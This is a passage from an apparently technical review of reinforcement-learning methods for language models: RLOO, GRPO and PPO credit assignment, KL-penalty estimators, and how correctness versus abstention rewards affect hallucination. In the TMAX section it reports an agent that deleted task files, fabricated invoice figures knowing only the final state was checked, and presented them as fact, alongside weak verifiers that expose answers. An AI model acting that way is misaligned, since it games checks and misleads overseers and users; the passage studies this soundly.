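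When rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one, GRPO's division by the standard deviation favours very hard and very easy questions. Suppose the program samples 16 completions per question. If one is correct, its advantage is 1 under RLOO and 3.87 under GRPO. If eight are correct, each has an advantage of 0.53 under RLOO and 1 under GRPO. GRPO therefore gives the harder question about twice as much weight, relative to the easier one, as RLOO does. This may help a policy learn a correct answer it rarely gives, but it may also reinforce a lucky guess. Since the standard deviation depends on the completion's own reward, the proof that RLOO is unbiased does not apply to GRPO.

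GRPO's loss also averages over the tokens of each completion. For the same negative advantage, each token in a 200-token answer gets a tenth of the weight it would get in a 20-token answer, so GRPO discourages a long false answer less per token than a short one. RLOO sums the tokens' log-probabilities without dividing by length, so each token gets the full advantage however long the answer is.

### Costs and credit

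These are the main practical differences between the algorithms, for a recipe with a reward model and a KL penalty:

| Method | Networks in memory | Completions per prompt | Baseline | Credit for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 3 | 1 | average reward in training so far | the whole completion's advantage |
| RLOO | 3 | 2 or more | average reward of the other completions | the whole completion's advantage |
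| GRPO | 3 | 2 or more | average reward of the group, then division by its standard deviation | the whole completion's advantage, divided by its length |
| PPO | 4 | 1 is enough | critic's prediction at that point in the text | its own advantage |

If a simple check computes the task reward, every row has one fewer network. The critic uses a disproportionate share of the memory because it is one of only two networks being trained, and training requires storing gradients and other running values for each parameter. The memory saved by dropping the critic depends on its size. InstructGPT's critic had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, so dropping it would have saved little.

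However, RLOO samples more completions per prompt than PPO, so a batch of 512 completions covers only 128 prompts at $k=4$, compared with 512 for PPO. Which method is more efficient depends on whether memory or generation time is the bottleneck.

PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO can all maximise the same KL-penalised objective, so the choice between them does not change the target policy. An algorithm that achieves higher reward therefore reduces hallucination only when false answers receive lower rewards.

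Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, found something similar for bias. They trained Llama 3 8B on the HH data with RLOO ($k=4$), with DPO and with ORPO, another method that learns directly from preference pairs. They gave the models tweets in African American English or Standard American English and measured which personality traits the models associated with the speakers. All three methods left these covert associations largely unchanged. The study had no PPO run and did not measure hallucination. Its result would be expected if the preference data hardly distinguished between biased and unbiased associations, because no optimiser can use a difference that the reward does not contain.

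For factual text, the choice of algorithm could matter most in credit assignment. RLOO, like REINFORCE, gives an invented date the same advantage as the true statements around it. PPO can in principle do better, and Wu and colleagues used it to reward each sentence separately. Ahmadian and colleagues tested only rewards for whole completions and left rewards within the text as an open question. RLOO has no obvious baseline for such rewards, because the fourth sentence of one answer may be about a different subject from the fourth sentence of another.

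## Estimating the KL penalty, and dropping it, 2020–2026

PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO share an objective that includes a KL penalty, which training programs have to estimate from samples. Several common estimation methods do not give the gradient of that penalty. Many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents omit the penalty.

### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas for estimating a divergence from samples. For a completion that the policy has written, let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$. Then

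$$k_1=-\ln u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\ln u$$

The estimator $k_1$ is the log ratio already in the shaped reward. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, but it is negative for every completion that is less likely under the policy than under the reference policy. Its positive and negative values largely cancel, which makes the estimate noisy.

The $k_2$ estimator squares the logarithm, which removes the negative values. Its average no longer equals the KL divergence, but it comes very close when the two policies are similar.

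The third formula, $k_3$, adds $u-1$ to $k_1$. This added term averages to zero under the policy's own probabilities, because $\sum_y\pi\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1)=1-1=0$. It tends to be high when $k_1$ is low, so it cancels noise without changing the average. $k_3$ is also never negative, because $\ln u$ is never greater than $u-1$.

In the earlier example, the policy writes two completions half of the time each, while the reference policy writes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2:

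| Estimator | First completion (u = 1.6) | Second completion (u = 0.4) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.155 |
| k3 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

The true divergence is 0.223 nats, so $k_2$ is about 19% too high here. Schulman ran the same comparison on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true value would take about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. With a true divergence of 0.5, the standard deviations were much closer (2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value), and $k_2$ was 25% too high.

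Schulman concluded that $k_3$ looked strictly better than $k_2$, but $k_3$ is not always better than $k_1$. If the policy in the example goes on to write the second completion 99% of the time, the divergence rises to 1.54 nats. $k_3$ is then 0.80 in 99 draws out of 100 and 74.6 in the remaining one, because the reference policy is 80 times as likely as the policy to write the first completion. Its standard deviation is 7.3, compared with 0.6 for $k_1$. In a batch that happens not to contain the first completion, the $k_3$ estimate would be about half of the true divergence. If that completion is a correct answer that the policy has nearly stopped giving, a chart of $k_3$ could easily understate the change.

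*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes another way to reduce the noise: a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever the program can compute one. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so the program can compute the exact divergence at each position, given the text so far. For one-token completions, this would give 0.223 every time.

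These formulas all require samples from the policy whose divergence they measure. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction on tokens from any other source. This matters for PPO because it takes several gradient steps on completions from the old policy.

### From a value to a gradient

Schulman noted that in reinforcement learning the KL divergence is often just a diagnostic, a number to watch during training. For that purpose an estimator only needs the right average. A penalty also needs the right gradient, and this is a separate requirement. When the parameters change, the average of an estimator $k$ changes for two reasons: the value of $k$ for each completion changes, and so does the probability of drawing that completion. By the log-derivative identity,

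$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

A program can use the estimator in two places, but each gives only one of the gradient's two terms. Adding $k$ to the loss and differentiating gives only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the random draw of tokens. Subtracting $k$ from the reward as a fixed number gives only $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta]$.

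The missing term may not matter for $k_1$, because the gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero by the same identity that justifies baselines. The reward version, which Ziegler and colleagues, InstructGPT and RLOO use, is therefore complete. In the loss, $k_1$ adds only noise, and the expected update is the same as with $\beta=0$, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The gradient of $k_2$ is $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$, whose average is the gradient that $k_1$ gives in the reward. So $k_2$ gives the right gradient in the loss even though its own average is wrong. This is only true if the program squares the log ratio of the whole completion. Programs often square the log ratio of each token and add the squares, which ignores the effect of an early token on how far later tokens diverge.

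For $k_3$ the gradient is $(1-u)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$, and both terms matter. The table gives the expected gradient for each use in the two-completion example, where a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the second completion to $\sigma(\theta)=0.5$. The correct gradient is 0.347.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.347 |
| k2 | 0.077 | 0.347 | 0.424 |
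| k3 | 0.047 | 0.300 | 0.347 |

Using $k_3$ in both places restores the correct gradient, because the two terms add up. The worst choice is $k_3$ in the reward alone, since its error can reverse the direction of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy writes the first completion 80% of the time, but the policy now writes the second 90% of the time. Then $k_3$ is 4.9 for the first completion and 0.7 for the second. The program subtracts these numbers from the rewards, so the update makes the first completion even rarer and moves the policy further from the reference policy. In this example, the penalty pushes in the wrong direction once the policy writes the second completion more than about 66% of the time. From then on, each step makes $k_3$ for the first completion larger and the next push stronger.

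### GRPO's KL term

GRPO, whose advantages contain only the scores, puts $k_3$ in the loss for each token. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trace this design to the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. For a one-token completion, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla k_3\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

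This is the gradient of the divergence with its arguments swapped. GRPO's term therefore estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ correctly but lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Shah and colleagues show that, for longer completions, it lowers the swapped divergence at each next token in contexts the policy itself has written.

The order of the arguments affects which changes the penalty resists. Take the two cases that showed the asymmetry of KL divergence earlier:

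| Change from the reference policy | Correct gradient (size) | k3 in the loss (size) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes up a completion: from 0.001 to 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| Drops a completion: from 0.5 to 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

GRPO's term resists new completions less than a third as strongly as the intended penalty does, and resists the loss of old ones about 70 times as strongly. In principle, this could protect correct answers that the reference policy often gives. But it would also protect common false answers, and it would resist a new falsehood less when the reward favours it.

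In practice the protection is much less reliable than you would expect from the average. Nearly all of the 0.50 in the bottom row comes from the one draw in a thousand in which the policy still writes the dropped completion. That draw contributes a gradient of about 500, and most training programs shrink very large gradients before applying them. If an answer never appears in a batch, GRPO can therefore lose it without the penalty having much effect.

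The direction of the divergence may also matter less than textbooks suggest. Shah and colleagues cite GX-Chen and others (2026), who found that how many different kinds of answer a policy retains depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

### Training runs with each version

Shah and colleagues checked the gradient analysis in a small model of binary sequences, where they could calculate the true gradient, and then trained language models with $k_1$ and $k_3$ in each position. They left out $k_2$. The main runs used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known one. They used RLOO with five completions per question and the starting model as the reference policy, and tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1,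 0.3 and 1.

| Version | Expected gradient | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable, best test results |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable for some values of β with Qwen, and for all but 0.1 with Llama |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | complete or partial collapse at every β, with both models |
| k3 in the loss | that of the swapped divergence | stable, weaker test results |

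With $k_1$ in the loss, the stable runs behaved much like runs without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero. The unstable runs show that zero-mean noise can still destabilize training. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward to its bias and variance. The reversed sign in the two-completion example is one way such a bias could cause collapse.

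Of the two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative gain with Qwen was 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. With Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than in science (3.7%). Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen for 150 steps with estimators in both the reward and the loss. Every version with a correct gradient beat $k_3$ in the loss, which supports their view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

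The comparison has a weakness, though, because the same $\beta$ does not restrain both stable versions equally. Lower values of $\beta$ gave better results for both, and the policies trained with $k_3$ in the loss stayed closer to the reference policy as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Part of their disadvantage may therefore come from too strong a penalty rather than from a biased gradient. Shah and colleagues did not compare the two versions at equal divergence, and they say their measurements of divergence and entropy do not explain the gap.

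On a further task, predicting the inputs or outputs of short programs, Qwen3-4B did best with no penalty. The penalty became useful in asynchronous training, where some machines generate completions while others update the policy, so the completions come from a policy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates and a small $\beta$ of 0.005. Runs without a penalty were unstable, as were those with $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward. Runs with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss remained stable, even though none of the four versions has an exactly correct gradient on old samples.

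None of these experiments measured hallucination. The science questions from MMLU come closest because they require factual knowledge, and the results suggest that a badly computed penalty can lower accuracy outside the training task. But a multiple-choice test does not measure how often a model invents facts when it writes freely. The experiments also suggest caution when a paper reports that "the KL penalty" failed to prevent false statements, because the program may have applied a different penalty from the one in the paper's formula, or none at all. In VeRL, a popular training library, users choose both the penalty's position and its estimator.

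### Setting beta to zero

Preference training needs a KL penalty partly because a reward model gives unreliable scores to texts far from its training data. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem avoids this, because it gives a correct answer a reward of 1 even if the reference policy would never have written the text around it. Lambert says use of the penalty declined mainly because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models are.

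If the answer check is accurate, the KL penalty can only lower the optimal policy's accuracy on the training questions. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The optimal policy then solves it in 0.27% of attempts at $\beta=1$, 96% at $\beta=0.1$, and 100% without the penalty.

Long completions make the conflict worse, because the log ratio in the shaped reward is a sum over tokens. If a chain of reasoning has 10,000 tokens and the log ratio averages 0.01 per token, the total is 100. Even at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the shaped reward loses 2 points, twice what a correct answer earns. (GRPO averages its KL term over the tokens of each completion, so it avoids this particular problem.)

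Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, as an example of work that argues for removing the KL penalty entirely, to let the policy explore and to save memory. Without the penalty, RLOO or GRPO needs only the policy in memory when the reward is a simple check. A compromise from the same year removes the penalty only on critical tokens, where exploration matters most.

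Developers of the largest open models have also dropped the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 (744 billion parameters) removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. He discusses training speed and stability but gives no hallucination rates for either family of models.

The argument for dropping the KL penalty when rewards are checkable holds only if the check covers what matters. A check on the final answer does not constrain the intermediate steps or the policy's behaviour on other kinds of prompts. If the reference policy's explanations were mostly true, the penalty provided some incentive to keep them true, and setting $\beta=0$ removes that incentive. Whether the explanations actually get worse has to be measured separately, because reward curves do not show it.

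### A small penalty in agent training

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, including Lambert, 2026) includes a brief, direct comparison of training with and without the penalty. The team started from Qwen 3.5 9B and trained agents to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The reward depended only on the outcome of each task. In the paper's first version, training on about 14,600 synthetic tasks raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 41.9% to 57.2%.

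Many of their runs collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward, so the final recipe has $\beta=0$. Ivison and colleagues do not report the coefficient or the size of either effect. They got more stability from larger groups (32 attempts per task instead of 8) and from a different limit on policy change. Instability increased when attempts went beyond about 10 exchanges between model and terminal, and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

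Ivison and colleagues did not measure hallucination either, but a revised version of the paper reports weaknesses in the checks that are relevant to it. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the original tasks. It classified 76% as having a verifier too weak to test the final state fully, a further 11% as making the answer or the tests accessible from the start, and only 8% as having no problem. These are one model's judgments, but they suggest that a reward described as "verifiable" can still be given for unfinished work. The team then repaired most of the tasks and dropped the remaining faulty ones.

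The other detail is a case of fabrication in a task on processing financial documents. The trained agent accidentally deleted the documents, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the invoice figures by hand instead of extracting them. Its reasoning shows that it knew the files were gone and expected to be evaluated only on the final state. The agent presented unsupported figures as fact, so this counts as hallucination in the broad sense, although it did so knowingly. The attempt scored zero. It is one of two clear cases that the team found in a light check. Without a comparison with the starting model or a run that kept the penalty, it can't show that removing the penalty made fabrication more likely.

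### Limits on divergence from the sampling policy

As the penalty for moving away from the reference policy disappears, it has become more important to limit how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch, as PPO's clip does. Lambert argues that for agents, this second divergence is now the one that causes training to fail.

Several things can make the two policies differ before the first update. In asynchronous training, the completions may come from a policy that is a few updates old. Large systems also use one program to generate text and another to train, and these programs can compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Ivison and colleagues found occasional large gaps between these probabilities with Qwen 3.5. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced the gaps.

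PPO's clip is poorly suited to such mismatches because it looks at the ratio of two probabilities. For a rare token, a tiny numerical difference can produce a huge ratio. *TMAX* therefore uses Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), a 2026 method that replaces the ratio with an estimate of total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The version in *TMAX* treats the vocabulary as only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation is then simply

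$$\big|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|$$

If this exceeds a threshold, here 0.1, the program can mask the token, which means that the token contributes nothing to the update. DPPO and PPO can disagree in both directions:

| Probability, old to new | Ratio | PPO's range of 0.8 to 1.2 | Change in probability | DPPO's limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 2.00 | outside | 0.001 | within |
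| 0.90 to 0.75 | 0.83 | within | 0.15 | outside |

The average training reward collapsed less with DPPO than with GRPO in the *TMAX* runs. Lambert writes that IcePop in the GLM-5 recipe and an interval on log ratios in Kimi's recipe serve the same purpose as DPPO. Like DPPO, they mask tokens instead of clipping them.

These methods, like PPO's clip, do not keep the policy near its starting point, and they can allow faster change than the clip does. Under perfect clipping, a completion's probability took 34 rounds to rise from 0.001 to 0.49. Under a perfect limit of 0.1 on total variation, the same rise would take five. The faster change helps if the completion is a correct answer that the policy rarely gives, but does harm if it is a falsehood that the reward scores as correct.

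### Staying close without a penalty

A policy trained without a KL penalty ($\beta=0$) does not necessarily move far from its starting model. Lambert shows one such GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, in which the KL divergence rose and then levelled off unevenly over about a million completions, while the reward kept climbing.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) offers an explanation. As Lambert summarises it, many different policies can solve a new task, and training on the policy's own samples tends to find one close to the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy answers a question correctly in its own words 20% of the time, correctly in a textbook's words 0.1% of the time, and falsely otherwise. SFT on the textbook would teach it to always give the textbook's correct answer, at a divergence of 6.9 nats from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness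 mostly samples and reinforces the policy's own correct wording, so it ends near a policy that always answers correctly in that wording, at a divergence of about 1.6 nats.

In the experiments Lambert reports, a policy's divergence from its starting point predicted how much it forgot of earlier tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The measure was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on prompts from the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. An ablation indicated that RL's advantage over SFT came entirely from on-policy data. Lowering the probability of bad completions, which SFT cannot do, made no discernible difference.

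Lambert also cites a 2025 study that trained models to navigate with absolute directions such as north and east, then tested them with relative ones such as left and right. Accuracy with relative directions rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% after SFT.

This is good evidence that a policy can keep much of its knowledge without an explicit penalty. It bears only indirectly on hallucination, because the results Lambert reports concern retained skills rather than false statements, and a policy that stays close to its starting point keeps learned falsehoods as well as knowledge. How close it stays also depends on the reward. Ziegler and colleagues' run without a KL penalty also trained on the policy's own samples, but it ended in gibberish because gibberish scored highest. On-policy training favors nearby solutions, but the policy can still move far away if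 the reward keeps rising in that direction.

### Moving the reference policy

A recipe can also adapt the restraint on the policy during training, a middle course between a fixed reference policy and none. The original method, used by Ziegler and colleagues, adjusts $\beta$ to keep the KL divergence near a target. Lambert notes that modern recipes have mostly returned to a small fixed $\beta$, if they keep the penalty at all, and that TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its controller for adjusting $\beta$.

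The alternative is to update the reference policy during training. Xu and colleagues did this for PPO with a slowly moving average. A simpler method replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. Shah and colleagues note, from earlier work on asynchronous training, that such resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty.

The formula for the optimal policy shows what resets do. If training reaches the optimum in each stage, every stage multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ once more, so after $n$ stages

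$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimal policy for the original reference policy with a KL coefficient of $\beta/n$. Each reset therefore weakens the penalty, even though $\beta$ stays the same.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) combines penalties for divergence from the reference policy and from the old policy, a method that beat standard PPO on helpfulness. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the sum of the two KL penalties equals, up to a constant, a single penalty for divergence from a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,w}\,\pi_{\text{old}}^{\,1-w}$. If the reference policy gives two completions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the old policy gives each 0.5, and the weights are equal, this intermediate policy gives them 0.67 and 0.33. It changes with the old policy during training, but the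 original reference policy always influences it, which resetting the reference policy does not guarantee.

Again, a moving reference policy can reduce or increase hallucination, depending on the reward. In the three-answer example with $\beta=2$, three resets lower the effective coefficient to 0.5. The share of false answers then falls from 48% to 17% under the reward for correct answers and abstentions, but rises to 66% under the reward for any confident answer.

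## Correctness rewards, guessing and abstention, 2025–2026

A reward that gives credit for abstentions, like the second one in the three-answer example, is unusual in practice. Most checks on a final answer give 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer. In 2025 several groups measured how training on these 0-or-1 rewards affects false answers, and then tried to change the rewards.

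### The break-even point

Under the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a policy with probability $p$ of answering a question correctly earns $p$ on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, and it still earns more on average than abstaining.

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $c$ and an abstention still earns 0, answering is better when

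$$p-c\,(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The break-even confidence is 50% with $c=1$ and 75% with $c=3$. A policy with 60% confidence should answer when $c=1$, for an average reward of 0.2, and abstain when $c=3$, where answering would average −0.6. Kang's reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one is equivalent to $c=1.5$, which gives the 60% threshold found earlier. If abstention earns $a$ instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(a+c)/(1+c)$.

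In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to tests as well as training. They compare a model that abstains whenever it is unsure with a similar model that always guesses. Suppose both can reliably answer 60 questions out of 100, and a guess on any of the other 40 is right one time in ten. The guessing model gets 64 right and 36 wrong, while the abstaining model gets 60 right and none wrong, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the guessing model first. With a penalty of $c=1$ for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score 28 and the abstaining model 60. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination benchmarks will not change much while the main benchmarks keep penalising abstention.

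*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces falsehoods to pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the paper expects a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. It argues that later training doesn't remove these errors because scoring rewards guessing over abstaining, but it doesn't test this with a training experiment. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, because annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

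Under a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the tilted policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of false answers to abstentions on every question, so in theory guesses should not replace abstentions where the policy has no chance of being right. But a network does not learn each question separately. If it cannot tell which questions it will get right, habitually answering earns an average reward equal to its accuracy, while abstaining earns nothing. The habit can then spread to questions that have no answer.

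### Unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested for this spread in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 answerable competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then gave the models three kinds of unanswerable questions: school word problems with missing information, factual questions such as where all the aliens are, and competition problems that another model, o3-mini, had made unanswerable. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

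Refusals fell sharply in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. In one example, someone erases one of a set of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The problem doesn't give the starting number, so it has infinitely many solutions. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37. That assumption is a hallucination in the broad sense, because nothing in the problem supports it.

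Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only a refusal earned the point. The table shows the refusal rates after ordinary training and after training with the mixture, with accuracy on answerable problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) in the last column:

| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, factual questions | Refusals, altered problems | Accuracy, AMC |
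|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

Training on altered mathematics problems also restored refusals on factual questions. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse, likely because it almost never refused during training, so PPO had few refusals to reinforce.

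The lower AMC scores may come from the reward. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the policy can tell, and $p$ its chance of solving the problem if an answer exists. Answering earns $(1-u)p$ on average and refusing earns $u$, so refusing is better when $u>p/(1+p)$. If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the policy has no other clue, refusing is better on any problem it solves less than 11% of the time. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that about 13% had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem. The AMC set has only 40 problems, though, and accuracy on MATH-500, a larger test, did not change for the three Qwen models.

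### Reasoning models against their predecessors

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (also cited as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*), compared twelve models with and without large-scale reasoning training. They used TruthfulQA, a similar Chinese test called HalluQA, and HaluEval, where the model must pick the factually correct one of two answers. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three. It answered truthfully 45.2% of the time on TruthfulQA and 51.1% on HalluQA, compared with 53.0% and 59.1% for V3. On HaluEval, it picked the correct answer 51.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for V3.

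This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. Four of the six reasoning models were made by training a base model to imitate 800,000 samples of DeepSeek-R1's output, without any added reinforcement learning. These distilled models had some of the worst scores. One picked the correct answer on HaluEval only 11.6% of the time, when random guessing would get 50%, so something other than ignorance must have contributed, perhaps answers in an unusable format. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored higher than GPT-4o on all three tests. The released models in each pair also differ in much more than the reward.

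Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation. If a policy is right with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the REINFORCE estimate is roughly $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its mean, or about 10 times the mean at $p=1\%$. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets no gradient, like the groups of four identical false years in the Ebola example. These are good reasons for false answers to persist, but they don't explain why false answers would become more common than before training. A further argument is that the policy must keep its output varied to find correct answers, and that this variety produces falsehoods. That is hard to reconcile with the concern about a policy that is certain of one wrong answer.

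### When false answers rise and when they fall

Two controlled studies each included a run that rewarded only correct answers, and this reward nearly eliminated abstention in both. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, with and without retrieved documents, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same two models on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, without documents.

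Since every response is correct, false or an abstention, the change in false answers equals the abstentions lost minus the correct answers gained. All figures are in percentage points, relative to the untrained model:

| Experiment | Abstentions lost | Correct answers gained | Change in false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Qwen, no documents | 15.1 | 5.9 | +9.2 |
| Wei, Llama, no documents | 14.8 | 4.6 | +10.2 |
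| Wei, Qwen, with documents | 12.9 | 9.3 | +3.6 |
| Wei, Llama, with documents | 8.1 | 14.5 | −6.4 |
| Gao and Huang, Qwen on NQ | 32.5 | 14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gao and Huang, Llama on NQ | 6.0 | 17.6 | −11.6 |

Correctness training raises hallucination when the starting model abstains a lot and has little accuracy to gain. It can lower hallucination when the model rarely abstained before training, as with Llama on NQ, or when the documents contain answers that it can learn to find. The 2026 results confirm that correctness training reduces abstention, but not that it always makes false answers more common. On questions beyond its knowledge, the model gives false answers where it would previously have abstained. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the correctness reward was wrong nearly 100% of the time.

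### Three-valued rewards

The main change in *TruthRL* is to give abstention a value of its own:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if the policy abstains}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is false}\end{cases}$$

This is the case $c=1$, with a break-even confidence of 50%. The comparison run paid +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and both runs used GRPO with the same KL-penalised objective. If a group contains one abstention and one false answer, the two-valued reward gives both −1 and neither gets an advantage, while the three-valued reward favours the abstention. These are the averages over the four question sets:

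| Model and setting | Untrained: correct / false | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |
| Llama, no documents | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

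The three-valued reward led to 6 to 10 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the two-valued reward, and 29 to 58 fewer false ones. On the hard CRAG questions, the policy trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and answered falsely the other 15.5%. The result held when three different language models judged the answers.

Wei and colleagues also tried other values for abstention, with these results on CRAG for Llama with documents:

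| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | False | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The policies abstain more as the threshold rises, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstention, but they judge by correct answers minus false ones, which equals the average reward when abstention earns zero. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer to the user, the run with a reward of 0.5 scores higher (51.6 to 49.2). The experiment shows that developers can choose how cautious a policy becomes, but it doesn't establish the right level of caution.

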